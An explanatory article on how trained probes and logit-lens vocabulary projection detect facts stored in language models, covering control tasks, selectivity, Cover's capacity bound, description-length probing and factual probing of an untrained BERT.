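# Trained probes and vocabulary projection as ways of detecting facts stored in a language model

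## Stored facts, trained probes and vocabulary projection

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. After the prompt "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The prompt does not contain that word, so the link between France and Paris must come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Researchers often look for such links in the model's internal state, partly because a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly. Two kinds of method are widely used. A trained probe is a small classifier fitted on labelled examples to predict the fact from the internal state. Vocabulary projection, whose simplest form is the logit lens, converts the same state into scores for the words the model can output, and needs no labels.

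### Hidden states and the unembedding matrix

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this literature studies, has a list of 50,257 tokens, and "The capital of France is" comes to five of them. Each token becomes a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, and then passes through 48 layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

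$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and token position $i$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward term $m$ transforms each position separately. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum, called the residual stream. Our five tokens and 48 layers give 240 hidden states, and we have to choose which one to search for Paris.

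The choice of token position matters because attention runs only backwards. The state at "France" depends only on "The capital of France", while the state at "is" can depend on the whole prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at various positions and counted how many had a known connection with the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly half, and in the middle and upper layers it was well above the share at other positions. However, the model's prediction comes from the last position in the prompt.

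To make that prediction, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has 50,257 rows, one per token, with 1,600 numbers in each. The dot product of the state with the row for "Paris" is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities.

### Four claims about one fact

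A stored fact is an association between a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris), that a model learned in training and holds in its weights. The claim that a model stores a fact is easy to confuse with three others: that a hidden state contains the fact, that the model uses it, and that the model outputs it.

To say that a model's weights store a fact is to make a claim about the model before it receives any prompt. Editing experiments give fairly direct evidence that weights store facts. Meng and colleagues changed a single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. On a benchmark of 10,000 such edits, the model produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Weights can also store many facts. According to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a transformer with 125 million parameters can memorise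 a million subject–relation–object triples with 95% accuracy.

A hidden state carries the fact if someone could work out "Paris" from the 1,600 numbers in that one cell of the grid, for one prompt. The weights may hold the fact even when the hidden state doesn't carry it, since a prompt about cheese doesn't require the model to retrieve a capital. The hidden state can also carry a fact that the weights don't hold. If the prompt reads "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", the model only has to copy the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that recall and copying use different mechanisms. Feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network were crucial when the model had to recall an answer, but removing them did comparatively little harm when the answer was in the prompt.

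The model uses the fact if the information in the state affects the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses separate criteria from Harding (2023) for whether a pattern of activations bears information about a property and whether the system uses that information for its task. Testing for use requires an intervention. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored hidden states to their clean values one at a time. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points.

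Finally, one can check whether the model outputs "Paris". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) used this test to define knowledge: a model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". But the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on invented capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". It completed that sentence with 99.5% accuracy and the list entry "- Capital of X:" with 0%. When they copied the hidden state just before the answer from the sentence prompt into the list prompt, accuracy rose to 96.3%, so the weights already held the facts.

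Much larger models show the same gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in something like its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning.

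A probe and a lens each read one hidden state, so they directly address whether that state carries the fact. At the final layer, the lens is the model's output step, so it also shows what the model outputs. It doesn't show this at earlier layers because, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never rank high at all. A probe at any layer gives no evidence about what the model outputs.

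Neither trained probes nor vocabulary projection establishes that a model uses the information they detect. In his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed information that a probe had found in a model's hidden states. The model's performance did not always fall much.

People usually want to know whether a model's weights store a fact. Trained probes and vocabulary projection both read the model's hidden states, so the answer has to be inferred. If a state carries "Paris", and neither the prompt nor the probe's training labels supplied it, then the weights must have.

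### Two linear readouts

A linear probe computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $y$ ranges over a list of answers that the researcher has drawn up, $A$ has one row per answer, and $b$ is a vector of offsets. The researcher collects hidden states with known answers and adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the predictions fit. The language model itself stays frozen.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In the form that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give, it computes

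$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its own output step. Some surveys leave the norm out, among them Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and then the two formulas look almost the same. They nearly are. Each takes the dot product of the hidden state with a set of fixed rows and passes the results through a softmax. Copy the "Paris" and "Rome" rows of $W_U$ into $A$, set $b$ to zero, and (normalisation aside) the probe becomes a logit lens with a two-word vocabulary.

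So the lens is a linear probe, but its directions come from the model's training, where they were learned for turning final-layer states into next tokens, rather than from a researcher's labels. A state from layer 12 may not keep its information in the same directions. Two later lenses insert a correction before $W_U$. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens derives one from a layer's average effect on the final layer.

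### A toy model with three tokens

Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with these unembedding rows:

- Paris: (1, 0, 0)
- Rome: (−1, 0, 0)
- the: (0, 1, 0)

No row uses the third number. This example compares the hidden state at some middle layer for a prompt about France with the one for a prompt about Italy. It leaves out normalisation, which in its simplest form divides a state by its overall size and would not change any ranking here.

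In version one, the model stores the capital in the first number. The France state is (2, 1, 0), and the lens gives scores of 2 for Paris, −2 for Rome and 1 for "the". In version two, the model stores the capital in the third number. The France state is (0, 1, 2), and the lens gives scores of 0 for Paris, 0 for Rome and 1 for "the". A probe that chooses between Paris and Rome can learn either arrangement. Its rows might be (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) in version one, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) in version two.

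| Version and prompt | Hidden state | Lens: Paris | Lens: Rome | Lens: the | Probe: Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, France | (2, 1, 0) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| One, Italy | (−2, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Two, France | (0, 1, 2) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Two, Italy | (0, 1, −2) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

In version two, the lens returns identical output for both countries, so its scores cannot be used to tell them apart. The probe works as well as before.

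Whether the toy model outputs "Paris" in version two depends on the layers above. If one of them adds the third number to the first, the final France state is (2, 1, 2) and the output is "Paris". If none does, the probe has found a difference that the model never uses. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases.

In a real model, where $W_U$ has 50,257 rows in 1,600 dimensions, almost every direction affects the lens's output at least slightly, so directions differ in how visible they are to the lens. Rai and colleagues cite Cancedda's finding that a limited set of directions, those which $W_U$ amplifies most, dominates the lens's output and obscures the others. Something close to version two does occur in real models. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) applied the lens to one feed-forward layer's output during the recall of capitals.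 That output was almost orthogonal to the rows for the country and its capital, and the lens gave both a probability of about zero. Yet the capital overtook the country in the running prediction at this layer.

The original post on the logit lens acknowledged that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would lose no information but make the lens useless. nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-2 does not do this because its layers only add to a running sum, which makes a change of coordinates unlikely.

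### Requirements, misses and overreports

A probe needs labelled hidden states, a closed list of answers and, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses*, a separate fit for each layer. Because the list is closed, the Paris–Rome probe will still divide all its probability between Paris and Rome when applied to a prompt about Australia. Probes need not be linear, but a larger probe takes more data. It may also learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns.

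The logit lens needs none of this. It ranks the whole vocabulary at any layer, including answers that nobody thought to list. When Merullo and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Medium on the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19. The lens does need a token that expresses the answer and a hidden state that already favours outputting that token. Rai and colleagues give the prompt "English translation for nourriture is". A model may encode that "nourriture" is French, but the lens is unlikely to show this because "French" is not the next word.

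A method can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to detect a fact that the model stores. An overreport is a claim that the model stores a fact, based on evidence that could have arisen without the model storing it. An overreport is an error even if the model does store the fact, because the evidence is insufficient.

The lens misses the fact in version two of the toy model, and either method will miss a fact if the researcher reads the wrong cell of the grid or uses a prompt that doesn't elicit the fact. A linear probe can also miss information that a state encodes non-linearly. For these reasons, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper uses of probes.

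Overreports are the more awkward problem for probes, because the labels themselves contain the facts. If we swap the labels in the toy model so that France goes with Rome, the probe fits just as well. It only needs the two states to differ, and they would differ even if the third number meant only "this prompt mentions France". Real hidden states nearly always allow this. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) cites the general result that anything one can extract from the text, one can also extract from the model's representation of it, as long as different inputs give different representations. The word "France" is in the text, so a probe that has seen enough labels can supply "Paris" even if the model doesn't store the fact.

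The difficulty is especially serious for capitals, because the probe can learn its weights for Paris only from examples about France. A researcher can instead choose a property that many subjects share, such as a country's continent, and test the probe on countries left out of its training data. A researcher can also run a control task, which means training the probe again on random labels to see how much it can memorise.

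The lens isn't trained on labels, so it cannot overreport in this way. But it returns only a token, which doesn't establish that the model stores the full triple of subject, relation and object. "Paris" may rank first because the prompt mentioned it a sentence earlier, or because the model associates Paris with France in a looser way unrelated to capitals.

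## Probes that learn random labels for words

A probe is trained on labels that contain the right answers, so a high score may owe more to the labels than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect for grammar rather than facts. They trained probes on a task with randomly chosen answers, which no language model could have learned, and a common kind of probe still got 92.8% of them right. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post about the same work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the model to a camera, which has not learned to recognise objects just because a network can be trained to recognise them in its photographs.

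### A random tag for every word

The model was ELMo, a 2018 language model that is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Its lowest layer builds a vector for each word from the word's spelling alone. Two further layers revise that vector using the rest of the sentence, and each produces 1,024 numbers per word.

The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word with its grammatical class in the sentence. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated by hand for grammar, uses 45 such tags, including singular noun, past-tense verb and full stop. Hewitt and Liang trained the probes on 39,832 sentences, containing about 950,000 words, and measured accuracy on 1,700 other sentences.

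The control task keeps the sentences and the 45 labels but assigns the labels to words at random. For each word type, such as "ran" as a dictionary entry, Hewitt and Liang drew one label, with common labels more likely than rare ones. They then gave that label to every token of the type, meaning each occurrence of "ran" in the text, whatever the sentence. In their illustration, "The cat ran quickly." gets the labels 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, while "The dog ran after!" gets 10, 15, 10, 42 and 42. "Ran" has label 10 both times, and "the" has the same label by chance.

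Because the labels were drawn at random, ELMo cannot have encoded them. But each word always has the same label, so a probe can learn them. To do this, it has to identify the word from its vector and map that word to the label it had in training. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new label for every token, the training labels would not have predicted the test labels, and every probe would have failed on the test sentences regardless of its capacity.

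Memorising works only for words that occurred in training, and this sets a ceiling on control accuracy. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose type the probe has seen, plus whatever guessing yields on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe the method that reaches it, which needs no training at all. Look the word up in the training data and return its label, and if it isn't there, return the most common label. The accuracy is

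$$1 - u(1 - m)$$

where $u$ is the share of test tokens with unseen types and $m$ is the share of test tokens that have the most common label. If 5% of the test tokens are new words and the most common label covers 15% of tokens, the ceiling is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or 95.75%.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $W_1$ has one row for each hidden unit.

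| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These four probes differ by at most 0.3 points on the real tags but by almost 29 on the random tags. The score on the real tags is therefore almost no guide to how much a probe can memorise. A network that labels 92.8% of words correctly with random tags could have got much of its 97.3% on the real tags by memorising, so that score alone is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

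How well a probe learns random labels depends on non-linearity as well as the number of weights. The rank-10 linear probe compresses the vector to 10 numbers and then computes 45 scores from them. The network with 10 hidden units has weight matrices of the same sizes, but it sets any negative numbers among the 10 to zero before computing the scores. This step raises control accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6% and real accuracy from 97.0% to 97.2%.

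Hewitt and Liang repeated the experiment on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The network with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control version, a selectivity of −0.7.

### Which restrictions helped

Several ways of restricting a probe raised its selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer worked with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also worked, but only at certain strengths that a researcher would have to search for. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences helped with part-of-speech tags, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a grammatical pattern than to memorise a label for each word. On the dependency task, the smaller training sets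 greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the 1,000-unit network fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early also made little difference for part-of-speech tags. Researchers normally use both techniques to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. On a control task, that gap can be small even for a probe that only memorises, because most test words also occurred in training.

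Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on the first recurrent layer than on the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, the extra 0.6 points of accuracy could come from better access to the words rather than from a better representation of grammar. They offered this as an alternative hypothesis, and their results don't show whether it is correct.

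### How many labels a linear probe can fit

Linear probes were the most selective in these experiments, but they still memorised a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags. In 1965, Thomas Cover published the exact capacity of a linear classifier in the simplest case, with two labels and no offset.

Take $n$ hidden states with $d$ numbers each. There are $2^n$ ways to label them yes or no. A linear classifier with weights $w$ answers yes wherever $w \cdot h > 0$. Suppose first that $n$ is no larger than $d$ and that the states are linearly independent. Write each desired answer as $y_i = +1$ or $-1$, and require

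$$w \cdot h_i = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

These are $n$ independent linear equations in $d$ unknowns, which always have a solution. So the classifier can fit every labelling, including absurd ones.

With more states than dimensions, some labellings become impossible. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of how many remain. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit, and add one more state. Each labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new state. It works with both labels if some valid dividing plane can pass exactly through the new state, because a tiny tilt then puts that state on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings have this property. Therefore

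$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

and, starting from $C(1,d) = 2$,

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

In two dimensions, this gives 4 of 4 labellings for two points, 6 of 8 for three, and 8 of 16 for four. The share is exactly one half whenever $n = 2d$.

An offset counts as one extra dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have $d = 4096$ dimensions, so the formula applies with 4,097. A linear probe can fit all labellings of 4,097 states, about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 states, exactly half for 8,194, about 1% for 8,400, and practically none for 9,000.

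If someone trains a linear probe on 4,000 cities and it fits every training label, they have learned nothing about the model, because the probe would have fitted shuffled labels just as well.

Cover's formula assumes general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of the states are linearly independent. Real data often lie in fewer dimensions than the space around them, and the number of possible labellings is then strictly lower, according to *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026). The figures for 4,096 dimensions are therefore upper limits. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that if the data fall into several components, the halfway point comes at twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. For example, if all the hidden states from one prompt template lie in a 300-dimensional subspace,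 a probe without an offset reaches the halfway point at 600 states instead of 8,192.

The ELMo experiment has about 950,000 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, far too many for a probe to memorise if they were unrelated. But all tokens of a word have the same control label, and their vectors are similar because each reflects the word's identity. The probe's problem is therefore closer to memorising one point per word type. A fairly small number of common words also makes up a large part of any English text, so a probe that has memorised only those words can get much of the way to 71.2% accuracy.

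### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea behind selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. For them, probing means estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ (here the tag) and a representation $R$:

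$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before looking at the vector, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a trained probe's average cross-entropy is never smaller than it. Subtracting that cross-entropy from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the vector contains about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex.

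They also object that choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Learning a language's vocabulary is largely memorisation, so they see no reason to penalise probes for memorising. And when a weak probe finds nothing, the information may still be there but hard to reach.

They proposed control functions as a baseline. A control function replaces the contextual vector with one that depends only on the word, and it doesn't randomise anything. One example is a fastText vector, which combines learned vectors for fragments of the word's spelling. For English tags, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a transformer from Google, reduced this to 0.23 bits and the best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39, so the context added 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages.

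In the same paper, Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English and reveal nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers really care about how easily a probe can extract the information, and that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

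The same problem applies to facts. Any hidden state that identifies France has complete information about its capital in this sense, even in an untrained model, so measuring that information cannot show which models store the fact. Researchers therefore need to limit either the probe or the examples used to train it.

The dispute is still open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the preference for simple probes as disputed, while the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as the standard baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) took a middle position, arguing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, both in theory and in its experiments.

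Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different difficulty. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no external classifier. This method trains 200 artificial tokens to put in front of the prompt, and GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They ran the control task on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 (%) |
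|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Network probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The prompt method has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, with 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8. But on the untrained model it could hardly learn even the real tags. Its accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag and 47.9% for the network probe. If control accuracy measured only the probe's own ability to memorise, it should not depend on which model supplies the vectors, but for the prompt method it fell from 74.5% on the trained model to 7.7% on the untrained one.

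Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison had already suggested something similar, since the same linear probe had different control scores on different layers. Their untrained baseline, however, gave the opposite result to Li and colleagues'. A linear probe memorised random tags better on an untrained recurrent network (75.7%) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2%). That network still received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, which probably explains the difference. In either case, control accuracy reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can tell words apart in that representation. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing two probes on one layer than for comparing layers or models.

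### Measuring the effort instead

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each of the 45 tags costs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits. If both have the same probe, Alice needs to send only what the probe leaves uncertain:

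$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total has to include the length of the probe's description. A probe that memorises a label for every word can make the encoded labels very short, but it then takes a long description itself.

Voita and Titov count this cost in two ways. The variational code treats the probe's weights as uncertain and charges for the precision with which Alice has to specify them, so weights that may take almost any value cost almost nothing. The online code never sends the probe at all. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

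$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A regularity that a probe can pick up from few examples makes almost all the later blocks cheap.

They reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe network that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The code lengths here are in kilobits and come from the variational code. The online code gave similar results.

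| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First recurrent | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second recurrent | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones. That makes sense, because those vectors identify the word but contain nothing about its context, which real tags sometimes depend on. Code length still ranked the tasks correctly, as the random tags took over 100 kilobits more to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy ranked the tasks in the wrong order for eight of them, and code length for none. The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first recurrent layer, the probe's second hidden layer shrank from 1,000 units to 35 for real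 tags and to 260 for random ones.

Code length puts the first recurrent layer back ahead of the second, with 85 kilobits against 103 for the real tags, whereas selectivity ranks the second layer higher. The gap between random and real tags is still larger on the second layer, at 509 kilobits against 385, so the two methods measured much the same pattern. They rank the layers differently because selectivity subtracts the control score, and so favours a layer where words are hard to identify, while Voita and Titov rank layers by the real task alone. Their method seems the more natural choice for measuring how readily a layer yields part-of-speech tags.

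### Random labels for facts

A control task detects memorising only if memorising can help on the test set. For example, "ran" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised the word's random label can label it correctly in the test. In datasets of facts, each city or person usually appears once, and researchers can split the dataset by entity so that every test entity is new.

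Suppose we probe for the continent of a city and give every city a random continent instead. In the formula for the best memoriser, the share of unseen types $u$ is then 1, so the accuracy is $1 - (1 - m) = m$, the share of the most common label. If 40% of the cities are labelled Europe, no probe's expected accuracy on the control can exceed 40%, even if it has memorised all its training data. The control score that selectivity subtracts is therefore at most 40 points, which we could have calculated by counting labels.

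Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. They put each word in only one part of the data and left out control tasks because this split already prevented memorising.

Other recent papers run the control anyway. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way probe on 13 models, and average accuracy dropped to 0.332, from between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels. But with three balanced classes and new test examples, a shuffled-label probe scores about one third even if it is very good at separating arbitrary classes. The drop therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the probe relies on meaningful labels and isn't simply separating arbitrary classes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences, and its control probes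 also stayed within about half a point of the accuracy achievable from label frequencies alone.

For numerical facts, subtracting the random-label probe's score can be misleading. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compute selectivity for numerical properties from $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains. On new entities, a probe trained on random labels can do worse than always predicting the average, which makes its $R^2$ negative. Subtracting that negative number would make the real probe's selectivity higher than its own $R^2$.

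A control with new entities detects one kind of overreport. If 80% of the objects in a dataset are green, a probe for an object's usual colour can score 80% by always answering green, and the control score makes this obvious. The control doesn't detect guessing from names. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 towns, half in Poland and half in Portugal, and the spelling alone indicates the right country for 90% of them. A probe that picks up only the spelling from the hidden state scores 90% on towns it has never seen. The control scores 50%, so selectivity is 40 points, even though the model may not store the location of any of these towns. Description length doesn't detect this guessing either, because a few spelling rules are quick to learn and take few bits to send, so the code would be short.

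The remedy is to design the control around whatever the probe might exploit. For properties of word pairs and triples, Wang and colleagues assign random labels to whole pairs and triples, not to single words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained a probe on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which states would produce the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the text. One of their controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. They report AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one,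 where 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.84 and this control 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

The same method would work for the towns. A researcher could shuffle the countries only among towns with the same ending and retrain the probe. The control would then also score about 90%, and the 40 points of selectivity would disappear. If the real probe did score higher than this control, the endings could not explain the difference.

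A simpler option is to train a classifier on the names without the language model, much as Pimentel and colleagues did with their control functions. Their fastText vectors would be a questionable choice for facts, though, because fastText learns them from a large body of text, so the vector for "Kraków" may already reflect sentences about Poland. A classifier given only the letters avoids this problem. Another possible baseline is an untrained copy of the language model, since its hidden states reflect the tokens of the name but nothing learned about the town.

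## Recovering facts from a BERT model that was never trained

An untrained copy of a language model stores no facts, so any facts a detection method recovers from one must have come from the labels used to train the method. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested their method on an untrained BERT, a check that by their account nobody had yet done for facts. They trained only the prompt and took the answers from BERT's own output layer, without adding a classifier. With random weights throughout BERT, the method still answered 16.6% of the questions in a standard benchmark correctly.

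### Handwritten and trained prompts

The benchmark is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Zhong and colleagues used the part from Wikidata, a public database of subject–relation–object triples. This part covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives the total as 34,039 facts. Only 937 of them belong to the two relations, "capital" and "capital of", in which each subject has its own object. In most of the others, such as place of birth, many subjects share an object.

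BERT learned to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so LAMA uses a manually written sentence for each relation, such as "Dante was born in ___". The answer has to be a single token from a list of about 21,000. BERT scores every token on the list, and its answer counts as correct if the right token ranks first.

The smaller version of BERT scores 31.1% with the handwritten prompts. Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as lower bounds, because a different wording might recover facts that the first one did not. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for better wordings automatically and reached 39.6%, which they called a tighter lower bound.

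LAMA is only a test set, so searching for good prompts requires other facts with known answers. Shin and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 facts per relation, none in LAMA. Their program, AutoPrompt, used these facts to find five-token prompts that made BERT give the right answers. The prompt for citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". AutoPrompt scored 42.2% on LAMA.

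Zhong and colleagues dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. In the basic form of their method, OptiPrompt, five trainable vectors stand between the subject and the blank. Each has 768 numbers, like BERT's own token vectors. BERT's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the five vectors to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

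where $D_r$ is the set of training pairs for relation $r$, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ filled in. Each relation takes 800 labelled facts for training and another 200 for development, which makes 41,000 labels in all. The best version starts from the vectors of the handwritten prompt's words and scores 48.6%.

If these scores are lower bounds, BERT stores at least 17.5 percentage points more of the facts in LAMA than the handwritten prompts revealed. This assumes that the training facts don't help with the test facts, which seems safe, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help you work out where John Donne was born.

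### Guessing without a language model

Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with two simple classifiers that use no language model. The first always gives the relation's most common answer in the training data, and it scores 17.3%. This works because some relations have the same answer most of the time. In LAMA, 72% of the answers for "continent" are Antarctica, and 60% for "native language" are French.

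The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the subject's name. For a name made up of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, it picks the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(w_i \mid o)$$

The first factor is how common the object is in the training data. The others measure how often each token occurs in the names of training subjects with that object. (The paper prints these factors as $P(o \mid w_i)$, but its counting formula gives $P(w_i \mid o)$.) This classifier scores 24.6% overall and 62.0% on "manufacturer", where always giving the most common answer scores 8.9%.

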